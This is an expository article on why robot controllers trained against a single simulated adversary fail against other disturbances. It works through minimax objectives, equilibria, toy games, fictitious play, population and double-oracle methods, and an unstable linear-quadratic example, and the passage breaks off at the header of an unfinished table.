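# Why controllers trained against one adversary fail against other disturbances

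## How a controller is trained against an adversary

Adversarial training is meant to make controllers robust. A controller is the rule a machine uses to turn sensor readings into motor commands. One learning program improves that rule in simulation while a second, the adversary, disturbs the machine, for instance by shoving a walking robot or adding errors to the motor commands. The adversary gains whatever reward the controller loses. Engineers hope that a controller trained this way will also work on slippery floors, with heavy payloads, and under other conditions that the simulation misrepresented.

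Often the controller learns only how to beat the one adversary it trained against. Its score can collapse against another adversary that pushes at the same points, with the same maximum force, but in a different pattern. Researchers call this overfitting, the general machine learning term for fitting the quirks of the training examples instead of the task. *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026), a paper on self-driving cars, calls overfitting to a specific adversary a core challenge. In its tests, competing methods often did well against the attacks they had trained against and worse against unfamiliar ones.

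### Trial and error in a simulator

Both programs learn by trial and error, using a method called reinforcement learning. At each time step, the program observes the state of the system (such as the angles and speeds of a robot's joints), chooses an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule that maps states to actions, or to probabilities of actions. It is usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely. The controller is the policy that learns the task; papers also call it the agent, the protagonist or the victim.

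Learning this way takes many trials, and a real robot would break long before finishing them. Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, called real-world training too expensive, dangerous and slow. So the trials run in a simulator, a program that calculates how the robot would move. The simulator needs a value for every mass and friction coefficient, and some of those values will be wrong. Pinto and colleagues give the example of a walker that learns on carpet and then has to cross ice.

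One response is to vary the doubtful values. In domain randomisation a designer lists the physical parameters that might be off, gives each a range, and lets the simulator draw new values for every run. There is no adversary. If $\xi$ stands for the drawn parameters and $J_\xi(\pi)$ for the total reward that controller $\pi$ can expect under them, the objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J_{\xi}(\pi)\big].$$

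This is an average, so it can hide a failure. A controller that scores 100 under nine friction values and 0 under the tenth averages 90, which is higher than a controller that scores 85 under all ten. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations*, Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) saw a simulated robot's controller make a similar trade. The designer also has to think of every parameter in advance, which Pinto and colleagues considered infeasible.

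### Modelling errors as an opponent's pushes

Control engineers took a different approach, called H-infinity control. It treats every error in the model as an extra force acting on an otherwise correct model, so engineers don't need to list what might be wrong with the model.

For example, suppose a cart on a level track weighs 1 kilogram in simulation and 1.5 kilograms in reality. A push $u$ accelerates the real cart at $u/1.5$. The simulated cart would move the same way if a second force $w = -u/3$ also acted on it, since $u - u/3 = u/1.5$. A controller that works in simulation against a force that always cancels a third of its push will therefore also work on the heavier cart, without any information about the cart's weight.

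This force opposes the controller at every step, whereas random jolts would mostly cancel out over a run. Morimoto and Doya noted in *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2000) that modelling errors in general can also produce strongly correlated disturbances, so the usual assumption of bell-curve noise may fail. H-infinity control instead designs the controller as one player in a game whose other player picks the most harmful disturbance.

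Morimoto and Doya applied that game to reinforcement learning, with one learner for the control and another for the disturbance. They trained the controller to swing up a 1-kilogram pendulum with a friction coefficient of 0.01. It could also swing up a 3-kilogram pendulum with thirty times the friction, which a controller trained without a disturber could not do. On the original pendulum, though, the controller trained without a disturber needed fewer swings.

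The disturbance class is the set of all disturbances an adversary can produce. The designer fixes it by deciding where the adversary acts and how strongly. For a one-legged hopping robot, Pinto and colleagues let the adversary push only on the foot. Vinitsky and colleagues let theirs alter the motor commands by up to 0.25, while the controller's own commands could reach 1. With the same limit on the cart, an adversary opposing the controller's full push could imitate a cart of up to 1.33 kilograms. Imitating the 1.5-kilogram cart would take an opposing force of 0.33, so that cart lies outside the class, and more training against this adversary would not reproduce it.

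Write $\nu$ for the adversary's policy, $\mathcal{N}$ for the disturbance class, and $J(\pi,\nu)$ for the total reward the controller can expect when the two meet. The aim is then

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}\ J(\pi,\nu).$$

The inner part of the formula finds, for each candidate controller, the adversary that reduces its reward the most. The outer part then selects the controller with the highest remaining reward. This is a zero-sum game because the adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's.

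The force limit determines how cautious the controller becomes. Pinto and colleagues note that with a limit of zero, the method is ordinary reinforcement learning. If the limit is very high, the adversary can always stop the controller from completing the task, so the controller has nothing to learn from.

### The training procedure

Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), a method from Pinto and colleagues, searches for a solution by training the controller and the adversary in turns.

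1. Give both networks random starting weights.
2. Freeze the adversary. Run the simulator with both policies acting, record the states, actions and rewards, and adjust the controller's weights to raise the total reward. Repeat this for a set number of updates.
3. Freeze the controller. Run the simulator again, and adjust the adversary's weights to lower the controller's reward, also for a set number of updates.
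4. Return to step 2 with the new adversary, and carry on until the policies settle or the planned rounds run out.

The planned number was 500 for the walking, hopping and swimming robots. The resulting controller did better than an ordinarily trained one in most of the original tests.

Step 3 is meant to prevent overfitting, which bears directly on the later failures. Pinto and colleagues warned that a controller facing a fixed adversary could overfit to that adversary's actions, so they made the adversary learn too. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), another driving paper, alternates between the two learners for the same reason, to keep the driving policy from overfitting to fixed attack patterns. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, still describe RARL as a dominant approach.

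Alternation only partly solves this problem, because the adversary's weights are fixed during each controller phase of RARL (step 2), which makes the adversary part of the environment. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, states as a proposition that fixing the other player's policy leaves an ordinary one-player problem. The optimal solution to that problem is a best response, meaning the policy that does best against that one opponent. Alternation replaces the opponent from time to time but does not expose the controller to the whole disturbance class at once, so the final controller may be little more than a good response to the last few adversaries it met.

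### What an equilibrium would guarantee

The alternation should stop at an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing only its own. Some games have no equilibrium if each side must stick to one fixed choice. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the faces match while the other wins if they differ. Whatever faces they show, the loser would have won by showing the other one. The only equilibrium has both players choosing heads or tails with equal probability, for an average gain of zero. Such a random choice is called a mixed strategy. A controller or adversary plays a mixed strategy by drawing one of several policies at random before each run and keeping it until the run ends.

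Allowing mixed strategies changes the objective to

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p,\ \nu\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big],$$

where $p$ is a distribution over controllers and $q$ a distribution over adversaries in the class. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium $(p^*, q^*)$ with average reward $v$. No adversary can push the reward below $v$ by deviating, because otherwise the adversary's side would gain from the change. Hence

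$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi\sim p^*}\big[J(\pi,\nu)\big]\ \ge\ v\qquad\text{for every }\nu\in\mathcal{N}.$$

The method is appealing because the average reward against any adversary in $\mathcal{N}$ is at least the reward at equilibrium, even if training never produced that adversary. The inequality guarantees nothing about changes the adversary could not have imitated, such as the 1.5-kilogram cart.

Running RARL also does not guarantee reaching an equilibrium. One reason is that the usual programs train a single controller against a single adversary, and a single pair may be unable to form an equilibrium. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) proves that when the adversary adds its actions to the controller's, the best robust policy may have to be random. Garrido-Merchán points out that this depends on a small design choice, namely whether the adversary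 sees the controller's action before choosing its own. If it does, a fixed rule can be optimal for the controller; if it doesn't, randomising can help.

The networks in common use add a little random noise to a preferred action at every time step. Vinitsky and colleagues argue that such a policy cannot represent a random choice between two opposite strategies, each held for a whole run.

Training can also fail to converge. In matching pennies, two players who keep switching to their best responses cycle through the four outcomes forever. Taking small steps does not guarantee convergence either. Garrido-Merchán works through a game in which the controller picks a number $x$, the adversary picks $y$, and the controller's reward is $xy$. The equilibrium is at $x=y=0$. If both start at 1 and simultaneously take small steps in the direction that helps them, with a step size of 0.1, their distance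 from the equilibrium grows by half a percent per step, from 1.4 to 3.8 after two hundred steps. A smaller step size slows this growth but does not stop it. If they instead take turns, one small step each, the distance stops growing, but they circle the equilibrium without getting closer.

An equilibrium is hard to compute at the scale of a real controller. Pinto and colleagues did not try, because the known exact methods take time that grows exponentially with the number of possible actions. Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, call the underlying optimisation problem potentially prohibitive for complex robots. Wu and colleagues state that an equilibrium is guaranteed to exist in games with finitely many states and actions, but a robot's joint angles vary continuously. They also describe adversaries that drive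 the robot into positions from which it cannot recover, where the controller learns very little.

### Two gaps and three tests

Call the adversary a controller met in training $\nu_{\text{train}}$. How far the controller has overfitted to it is the gap within the class:

$$G_{\text{in}}(\pi)\;=\;J(\pi,\nu_{\text{train}})\;-\;\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{N}}J(\pi,\nu).$$

The gap is never negative because the training adversary belongs to the class. At a true equilibrium, the gap is zero. It is one of the two parts of what game theorists call exploitability, the total amount the two players could gain by switching to best responses.

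The gap outside the class concerns changes that no adversary in $\mathcal{N}$ could produce. With $\xi_0$ for the physics of the training simulator, $\xi$ for the changed physics and the adversary switched off, it is

$$G_{\text{out}}(\pi,\xi)\;=\;J_{\xi_0}(\pi)\;-\;J_{\xi}(\pi).$$

Training programs print $J(\pi,\nu_{\text{train}})$ at the end. This value is only the first term of $G_{\text{in}}$ and does not appear in $G_{\text{out}}$. A high value may come from a strong controller or a weak adversary. Vinitsky and colleagues add that a low value may likewise come from a weak controller rather than a strong adversary.

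A small game from Garrido-Merchán shows how misleading the figure can be. Play alternates between two states, and each step's reward is weighted 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. In state A, the players play matching pennies for one point. In state B, the controller's first action earns it 0 if the adversary plays its first action and 3 if the adversary plays its second. The controller's second action earns it 2 or −1 in the same two cases. In both states, the controller plays its first action 80 percent of the time and the adversary plays its first action 25 percent of the time. Starting from A, the controller's expected total is 6.71. The most any controller could guarantee itself is 4.74, so part of the score comes from the adversary's poor play.

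The same payoffs also determine this controller's worst-case total. An adversary that exploits the 80 percent habit holds the controller to −0.6 per visit to A and 0.4 per visit to B. The totals then satisfy $V_A = -0.6 + 0.9\,V_B$ and $V_B = 0.4 + 0.9\,V_A$, which gives $V_A = -1.26$. The total logged in training would be 6.71, almost 8 higher than this worst case within the class.

In a game this small, the minimum can be found in two lines of algebra. Nobody can compute it for a neural network that controls a robot, so researchers estimate the gaps by experiment, and three tests are common.

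The swap test needs several training runs that differ only in their random starting weights. Each controller then meets the adversaries from all the other runs. *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) arranges such results in a square table, with pairs that trained together on the diagonal and pairs from different runs everywhere else. If $\bar{D}$ is the average on the diagonal and $\bar{O}$ the average off it, the proportional loss is $(\bar{D}-\bar{O})/\bar{D}$. In a two-player game of laser tag, where the table held the two players' combined score, pairs from the same run averaged 30.44 and pairs from different runs 20.03, a loss of 34 percent. On another map the loss was 72 percent. In a game of collecting apples, where the players hardly needed to react to each other, it was 0.3 percent.

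In the fresh-adversary test, the experimenter freezes the finished controller and trains a new adversary against it from scratch. This is harsher than swapping in an adversary trained against another controller, because the new adversary learns the weaknesses of the one being tested. Ordinary reinforcement learning is enough to train it, since the controller no longer changes. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same method for competing game players, training a new opponent until it stops improving and taking its success rate as the estimate of exploitability. Pinto and colleagues ran a version of the test in 2017.

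Both tests can prove that a gap exists, but not that there is none. Every adversary tried belongs to the class, so the true minimum is at least as low as the worst result found. A new adversary that fails to hurt the controller's performance may have learned badly. In the swap test, the adversaries from the other runs may also all be weak, a possibility Vinitsky and colleagues raise about their own results.

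The changed-physics test estimates the gap outside the class. The experimenter removes the adversary, changes the mass or friction in the simulator and measures the reward again. The experimenter should first check that the change lies outside the class. For the cart above, with its force limit of 0.25, an extra 200 grams falls inside the class and an extra 500 grams falls outside it. Some tests keep the physics and raise the force instead, which makes the boundary easy to see. *Taming the Adversary* (2026) trained adversarial controllers for one task with disturbances of up to 5 units, so only its test at 6 units exceeded the training limit. For another task the training limit was 2.5 units, so the tests at 4 and 6 units both exceeded it.

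## Leaning against the wind: a one-step game solved by hand

To show how training against one adversary can backfire, Vinitsky and colleagues describe a robot that must walk east while an adversary blows wind at it from the north or the south. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north. It keeps leaning when the wind stops and may become unstable. Their example has no numbers, so the version below adds illustrative ones and reduces the walk to a single decision.

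The controller picks a lean $c$ between −1 (fully south) and 1 (fully north), and the adversary picks a wind $w$ between −1 (a full south wind) and 1 (a full north wind). Neither sees the other's choice before choosing. The controller's reward is $-(c-w)^2$, which is zero when the lean matches the wind and negative otherwise.

A controller trained only against $w=1$ picks $c=1$, and its training log would show a loss of 0. The same controller has a loss of 1 when there is no wind and 4 in a full south wind. All three winds belong to the disturbance class, so the controller's gap within the class is 4, the largest possible in this game.

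Standing upright is much safer, since $c=0$ never costs more than 1. No controller can guarantee less than that. The adversary can toss a coin between the two full winds, and against the coin a lean of $c$ costs on average

$$\tfrac12(c-1)^2+\tfrac12(c+1)^2=c^2+1.$$

So $c=0$ and the coin toss form the equilibrium. The controller needs only one lean, but the adversary has to randomize between two winds, because the controller's best response to any fixed $w$ is $c=w$, and the adversary would then gain by changing $w$.

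### Chasing the wind, or settling on one side

If the controller and the adversary take turns finding their exact best responses, they cycle. The controller leans north against a north wind, the adversary switches to a south wind, the controller leans south, and the adversary switches back to a north wind. The cost is 0 after every controller phase and 4 after every adversary phase. An engineer who stops after a controller phase gets a perfect score and the largest possible gap, no matter how many rounds have run.

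Neural networks learn in small steps, which can lead to a different outcome. The cost changes with the wind at a rate of $2(w-c)$. An adversary that follows this slope moves the wind away from the controller's lean, while the controller moves its lean towards the wind. Suppose they start at $w=0.2$ and $c=0$, and each moves by 0.1 times the slope at every step. Both drift north by 0.04 per step. After 20 steps the wind has reached its limit of 1 and the lean is 0.8. The controller then closes a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, and after ten more steps it leans 0.98 at a cost of 0.0005.

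The adversary never tries the south wind, which would now give the controller a loss of 3.9. To get there in small steps, it would first have to pass through the winds between 0.6 and 1, which all do less harm than the full north wind against a lean of 0.8.

This barrier shrinks as the lean approaches 1, so a little noise can carry the adversary across it. With the lean at 0.98, a random slip to $w=0.95$ puts the wind on the other side of the lean, where the slope points south. Wind and lean then drift south together, 0.03 apart, until the wind reaches its southern limit after 325 steps. The cost stays at 0.0009 throughout, so the log is flat while the controller swings from one extreme to the other, passing the safe lean of 0 without stopping.

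The side on which a run ends depends on its random starting weights, and a swap test would reveal this. Suppose five of ten runs end on each side. Each controller's loss is about 0 against its own adversary but averages 2.2 against the other nine, because five of them blow from the opposite side and each causes a loss of 4.

### Several adversaries at once

Vinitsky and colleagues therefore train the controller against a population of adversaries that start from different random weights. Each run uses one adversary, chosen with equal probability. The controller learns from every run, while each adversary learns only from the runs in which it acted.

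In the wind game, an adversary that takes small steps ends up on the side of the controller where it started. If $n$ adversaries start on random sides, the chance that they cover both sides is $1-2^{1-n}$, or 75 percent for three.

Having adversaries on both sides is not enough to reach the equilibrium. Suppose two of three adversaries blow from the north and one from the south. The controller minimizes its average cost by setting $c$ to the average wind, $1/3$, which gives an average cost of 0.89. Its worst cost is $(4/3)^2=1.78$, in a south wind. This is well below 4 but well above the 1 that $c=0$ guarantees. The table gives the worst cost averaged over all possible combinations of starting sides.

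| Adversaries | Chance of covering both sides | Average worst cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 4.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.50 |
| 3 | 75% | 2.33 |
| 5 | 94% | 1.95 |
| 11 | 99.9% | 1.58 |

Progress is slow because the two sides are rarely equal in number. One fix, suggested by Vinitsky and colleagues, is to train against only the strongest members of the population instead of drawing all adversaries with equal probability. This would work in the wind game. At $c=1/3$ the south wind does the most harm, so the controller would train against it alone and lean further south until the north wind became more harmful. With small steps, the lean would hover near 0.

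The population also depends on its adversaries searching imperfectly. If all three could find their exact best response to $c=1/3$, they would all choose the south wind, and the population would cycle just as a single adversary does. Vinitsky and colleagues rely on random starting weights and noisy gradients to keep the adversaries different, and give them no extra reward for it. Populations did make their simulated robots more robust, but the researchers say they have no compelling theoretical explanation for this.

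One adversary can't toss the coin by itself using the step-by-step noise of the usual networks, because that noise is drawn anew at each step. Over 100 steps, a steady wind that pushes the robot one unit per step moves it 100 units. A wind that picks its side at random at each step typically leaves the robot about 10 units off course, so a controller trained in that wind learns that gusts cancel out.

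Vinitsky and colleagues ask whether a single adversary would do as well as a population if it received a random number as an extra input. In the wind game, one coin toss per run would be enough in principle, with heads for north and tails for south, but the adversary would still have to learn to use it. If its responses to heads and tails both start north of the controller's lean, small steps will move both to the full north wind. If the two starting points are independent, this adversary covers both sides half the time, as often as a population of two does.

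### A game in which the controller has to randomise

A different game reverses the roles. It comes from *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, which introduced the noisy-action formulation that many later experiments use. The controller chooses an action $a$, the adversary chooses an action $b$ from the same range, and the machine carries out the blend

$$(1-\alpha)\,a+\alpha\,b .$$

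$\alpha$ determines the disturbance class. The paper compares this disturbance to a constant interfering force. Vinitsky and colleagues instead add the two actions and limit each separately, because limiting the sum would let a controller cancel the adversary by keeping its own command at the maximum.

The paper's example has a single state, actions between −1 and 1, and a reward equal to the square of the blended action. The controller pushes the blend away from zero, in either direction, and the adversary pushes it toward zero. With $\alpha=0.25$, the best fixed action is 1 (or −1). Against 1, the adversary plays −1, so the blend is $0.75-0.25=0.5$ and the reward is 0.25.

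A controller that tosses a coin between 1 and −1 does better. Against any $b$ its average reward is

$$\tfrac12(0.75+0.25b)^2+\tfrac12(-0.75+0.25b)^2=0.5625+0.0625\,b^2,$$

so the adversary can do no better than $b=0$, and the controller is sure of 0.5625. The last step of the paper's proof has $b$ where it should have $b^2$. Read literally, that line would let the adversary push the reward down to 0.5 by choosing $b=-1$. With the square restored, the paper's stated result of $(1-\alpha)^2$ is correct.

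Controllers restricted to fixed actions cycle in this game too. The best response to $b=-1$ is $a=-1$, which earns 1. The adversary then switches to $b=1$ and brings the reward back to 0.25, and so on.

In the wind game only the adversary needs to mix, while in the squared-reward game only the controller does. Both results follow from the curvature of the square. A player who wants a square to be small can replace any random mixture with its average and do at least as well, whereas a player who wants it to be large does best by choosing unpredictably between the extremes. The choice of remedy therefore depends on the game, because a population of adversaries can steer the controller to $c=0$ in the wind game but cannot raise a fixed action's guarantee above 0.25 in the squared-reward game.

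A small change in the disturbance removes the need to mix. The same paper considers an adversary that acts like a sudden push, taking over completely with probability $\alpha$ and otherwise doing nothing. The average reward is then $(1-\alpha)a^2+\alpha b^2$. The two choices no longer interact, so $a=1$ is best whatever the adversary does, and it guarantees 0.75. The paper proves that some fixed rule is always optimal for disturbances of this kind.

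### Why gradient steps go round in circles

In the game with payoff $xy$, where the controller sets $x$ and the adversary sets $y$, small simultaneous steps lead away from the equilibrium. The updates, with a step size of $\eta$, show why:

$$x'=x+\eta y,\qquad y'=y-\eta x .$$

Squaring and adding makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

$$x'^2+y'^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

The step is always perpendicular to the line from the current point to the equilibrium at zero, so it can never bring the point closer to the equilibrium, however small $\eta$ is.

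If the players take turns, the adversary responds to $x'$ instead of $x$. The quantity $x^2+y^2+\eta xy$ then stays constant, so $(x, y)$ remains on a slightly squashed circle.

Such orbits are common in zero-sum games. *Disc Game Dynamics* (Lechon-Alonso, Dennehy and colleagues, 2025) reviews results for the replicator equation, a standard model in which strategies that do better than average spread. When the equilibrium mixes all strategies, the model's solutions stay at a constant distance from it in continuous time but move away from it when simulated in discrete steps.

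The players converge if they look one step ahead. In the extragradient method, described by Garrido-Merchán, each player takes a trial step, computes the slopes there, and then applies them from its original position. On $xy$ with $\eta=0.1$, starting at $x=y=1$, the distance from the origin shrinks by half a percent per step, falling from 1.41 to 0.52 in 200 steps.

But looking ahead does not help a learner that is stuck. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves this for the payoff $x^2y^2-xy$, with $x$ and $y$ both between −2 and 2. The equilibrium is again at zero. In the limit of small steps, ordinary gradient updates and extragradient behave identically, and from any start with $xy>0.5$ both come to rest on the curve $xy=0.5$.

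Starting from $x=1.5$ and $y=1$, for example, the pair slides to about $x=1.78$, $y=0.28$ and stops with a payoff of −0.25. The controller could raise that to 0.88 by jumping to $x=-2$, but it stays where it is because it has reached the bottom of a valley, where its slope is zero.

### Responding to the whole history

Brown proposed fictitious play in 1951. Each round, both players choose the best response to all of the opponent's past choices, weighted equally, instead of only the latest one.

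In the wind game, the controller's best response is the average of all past winds, and the adversary's is a full wind from the side opposite the average lean. Both start at 1. The wind blows north for 1 round, south for 6, north for 14 and south for 22, where each direction is the side it comes from. After the three changes of direction, the lean peaks at −0.71, 0.43 and −0.30 in turn. The lean approaches 0 and its worst cost approaches 1, but the wind keeps switching sides at full strength, and only the adversary's average approaches the coin toss.

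In the squared-reward game, the controller is the one that keeps switching, which is more of a problem because the engineer wants to use the controller. Garrido-Merchán runs fictitious play on matching pennies for 20,000 rounds. Both players' overall frequency of heads ends at 0.5025, very near the equilibrium of 0.5. But in every round each player picks either heads or tails with certainty, and an opponent who knew that choice would win every time.

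Robinson proved in 1951 that the averages always approach equilibrium in zero-sum games with finitely many choices. The rate took much longer to settle. Karlin conjectured in 1959 that after $t$ rounds the gap, the total the two players could gain by deviating from their averages, shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-1/2}$. At that rate, cutting the gap to a tenth takes 100 times as many rounds.

*Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues, 2025) proved Karlin's rate for a family of games that generalise rock-paper-scissors, provided both players start the same way. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) showed that the rate does not hold for all games, using a game with ten choices per player in which the gap shrinks only as $t^{-1/3}$.

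In *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026) constructed, for every whole number $k \ge 2$, a game in which fictitious play converges at rate $t^{-1/k}$. Reducing the error tenfold can take 10,000 times as many rounds with 20 choices per player, and 100 million times as many with 76. They designed these games to be slow, so a robot's training need not be as slow. But when every round means training a neural network, even Karlin's rate requires a lot of computation.

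The averages may also fail to settle on any one strategy. Moon (2026) proves this in *Zero-Sum Fictitious Play Cannot Converge to a Point* for certain games in which one player has a range of equilibrium mixtures. Multiplying every payoff in one of Moon's examples by four gives the wind game restricted to leans of −1, 0 and 1 and winds of −1 and 1. In this restricted game, any share of north wind between 25 and 75 percent is an equilibrium strategy for the adversary. The average share approaches that range but never converges to a single value within it.

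This does not hurt the adversary while the controller has only three leans to choose from. A controller free to choose any lean would respond to a 75 percent share of north wind with $c=0.5$, whose worst cost is 2.25. So an adversary mixture that is optimal against a short list of controllers can still be poor for training a new one.

### Choosing the weights from a table

Lanctot and colleagues proposed policy-space response oracles, an algorithm that keeps every policy from earlier rounds and calculates how often to use each one. For a controller and an adversary, it works as follows.

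1. Start with one policy on each side.
2. Simulate every controller against every adversary, and enter the average rewards in a table.
3. Treat the table as a small game and compute a mixed strategy for each side.
4. Train a new controller against the adversaries' mixture and a new adversary against the controllers' mixture, using ordinary reinforcement learning.
5. Add both to the table and return to step 2.

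Step 3 determines which method this is. If the mixture puts all its weight on the newest finished opponent, the procedure is the best-response chase described above. If it weights all earlier opponents equally, the procedure is fictitious play. If it is an equilibrium of the table, the procedure is double oracle, an older algorithm.

Starting from $c=1$ and $w=1$, double oracle solves the wind game in three rounds. The first round adds the south wind, and the second adds the south lean. In the equilibrium of the resulting two-by-two table, each side chooses between its two options with equal probability. The best response to this even mix of winds is $c=0$, which the third round adds. From then on, the controllers' mixture puts all its weight on $c=0$, whatever other leans or winds are added. A population with equal weights would have led to this lean only if it were split evenly between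 the two winds.

Double oracle always reaches an equilibrium in two-player games with finitely many choices, but it may have to add every possible policy first, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. With neural networks, each round requires two full training runs, and having 20 policies per side requires simulating 400 pairings.

Lanctot and colleagues also warn that responses to equilibrium mixtures may do badly in situations that equilibrium strategies never reach. So they give every policy in the table a minimum probability, which keeps new policies training against old opponents that seem beaten.

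### Adding noise to the weights

Kamalaruban and colleagues avoid the growing table by sampling. They add random noise to the network weights at every update, a technique called Langevin dynamics. For the controller's weights $\theta$ the update is

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta J+\sqrt{2\eta}\,\epsilon\,\xi,$$

where $\nabla_\theta J$ is the slope of the reward, $\xi$ is a fresh draw from the standard bell curve and $\epsilon$ sets the strength of the noise. The adversary's update has the opposite sign in front of the slope. With the opponent held fixed, the weights do not come to rest at one best value. They wander, and spend more time where the reward is higher, so the values they visit amount to a sample from a distribution over policies. The algorithm takes several noisy steps against a fixed opponent, keeps a running average of the weights it visits, and moves the current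 weights part of the way towards that average.

The noise also frees stuck learners. On the payoff $x^2y^2-xy$, Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that from any point on the curve $xy=0.5$, the expected value of $xy$ falls after two noisy steps. From the resting point at $x=1.78$, $y=0.28$, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\epsilon=1$, it falls from 0.5 to 0.48. But the noise in each step has a standard deviation of 0.45, so $xy$ can easily rise in a single run.

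The method was tested on eight simulated control tasks with the noisy-action formulation at $\alpha=0.1$, and the masses and friction were changed after training. It outperformed both ordinary gradient training and extragradient. It also succeeded on an inverted pendulum, where earlier noisy-action training had failed.

The equilibrium argument may not fully explain the results. In a further experiment, controllers trained with the noise but without the adversary did as well as or better than those from gradient training with an adversary. The researchers claim only that sampling makes training more stable, and leave open whether a mixed equilibrium is a better goal.

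### Turning a mixture into one controller

Fictitious play and policy-space response oracles produce a collection of policies with a probability for each, but an engineer usually wants to install one network.

Averaging the actions helps in some games and hurts in others. In the wind game, the average of a north lean and a south lean is $c=0$, the best possible choice. In the squared-reward game, the average of 1 and −1 is also 0, but the adversary can then hold the reward to 0, whereas either action alone would have guaranteed 0.25. Averaging the weights of two networks is no safer, because a network's output is not proportional to its weights, so the averaged network may behave like neither original.

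The engineer could instead store all the networks and draw one at the start of each run. This preserves the guarantee only on average over many runs, and only if the adversary cannot tell which network is active. If the adversary learns that the controller has drawn $a=1$, the guarantee drops from 0.5625 back to 0.25.

Neural fictitious self-play, which Garrido-Merchán describes, trains a second network to imitate the player's own past behaviour, so that one network represents the whole history. This is enough in a one-step game. Over a longer run, a network without memory would choose again between its old strategies at every step, and could lean north at one step and south at the next. To keep leaning the same way, it would need some record of which side it had chosen.

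The Langevin method samples many settings of the controller network's weights during training but returns only the last, so it ends with a single controller rather than a mixture.

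## A linear system with one state: training that ends in instability

The wind game ends after one choice, but each action affects a machine's state at the next time step, so errors can build up. A bad controller can make the machine unstable, meaning that a small deviation grows without limit. *On the Stability and Convergence of Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Hu and Başar, 2020) showed that RARL can produce such controllers even when the machine's state is a single number and the learners follow exact gradients, with no sampling noise.

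They worked in the linear-quadratic setting, a standard test bed in control engineering. The next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the two players' actions, and the score is a sum of squares. Control engineers minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, so here the controller wants a low number and the adversary a high one. With $u$ for the controller's action and $w$ for the adversary's, the state $x$ follows

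$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+Cw_t,\qquad A=2.7,\quad B=-0.45,\quad C=-0.15.$$

If neither player acts, any deviation from zero grows 2.7-fold at every step. Both players respond in proportion to the state, with $u=-Kx$ and $w=-Lx$, so each policy is one number, called a gain. Substituting them gives $x_{t+1}=m\,x_t$ with

$$m=A-BK-CL=2.7+0.45K+0.15L .$$

The system is stable when $m$ lies between −1 and 1. Without the adversary, any $K$ between −8.22 and −3.78 keeps it stable, and $K=-6$ brings the state to zero in one step. A gain nearer zero corrects too little, and a more negative one overshoots.

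Each step costs $Qx^2+R_uu^2-R_ww^2$, with $Q=1$, $R_u=1$ and $R_w=2.0736$. The last term charges the adversary for its effort. It replaces the force limit of the earlier examples, so the adversary may push as hard as it likes, at a price. Since $x^2$ changes by a factor of $m^2$ per step, the costs form a geometric series. A run that starts at $x_0$ costs $F(K,L)\,x_0^2$ in total, where

$$F(K,L)=\frac{Q+K^2R_u-L^2R_w}{1-(A-BK-CL)^2}=\frac{1+K^2-2.0736\,L^2}{1-m^2}.$$

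This formula is valid only for a stable pair of gains. For $K=-3$ and $L=0$, the state grows by a factor of 1.35 per step and the true cost is infinite, but the formula returns −12.2, which looks like an excellent score. A finite cost does not prove stability either. With $K=-3$ and $L=2.196$, the positive and negative terms cancel at every step, so the total cost is zero even though the state grows by a factor of 1.68 per step.

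Zhang and colleagues report equilibrium gains of $K^*=-5.4957$ and $L^*=0.8834$ and map the stable regions. The costs and growth factors below are calculated here from their formulas. At the equilibrium, the cost factor is 34.0, and no adversary can raise it against $K^*$.

### A stable controller that gives the adversary no best response

Suppose training starts from the controller $K=-4.6$, which is stable without an adversary ($m=0.63$). RARL freezes this controller and trains the adversary, starting from $L=0$.

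The cost factor is 37 at $L=0$, 51 at $L=1$, 103 at $L=2$ and 513 at $L=2.4$. It grows without limit as $L$ approaches 2.47, where $m$ reaches 1 and deviations stop shrinking. The penalty on effort is too low to restrain the adversary. At $L=2.47$, the adversary's penalty is $12.6x^2$ per step, while the controller's cost is $(1+4.6^2)x^2=22.2x^2$.

The adversary therefore has no best response. In the simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the adversary's gain moved directly toward the unstable region even with a step size of $10^{-10}$. Once the system is unstable, the cost is no longer well defined and learning cannot continue. A physical machine might be damaged before learning stops.

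*Taming the Adversary* describes the same difficulty for neural networks. Without a restraint on the disturbance, the adversary can make the cost arbitrarily high by increasing the disturbance. The linear example does have a restraint, which works for some controllers but fails for $K=-4.6$.

### A controller that comes to depend on its adversary

Zhang and colleagues then start from $K=-6.6$, for which the adversary does have a best response. With up to 100 updates per phase and a step size of 0.005, the adversary settles at $L=-2.5606$, and the cost factor is 54.1. RARL freezes this adversary and trains the controller.

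The table follows the controller as its gain rises. The worst-case cost is the highest that any adversary of the form $w=-Lx$ could cause.

| $K$ | Cost against the frozen adversary | Growth per step with it | Growth per step without it | Worst-case cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
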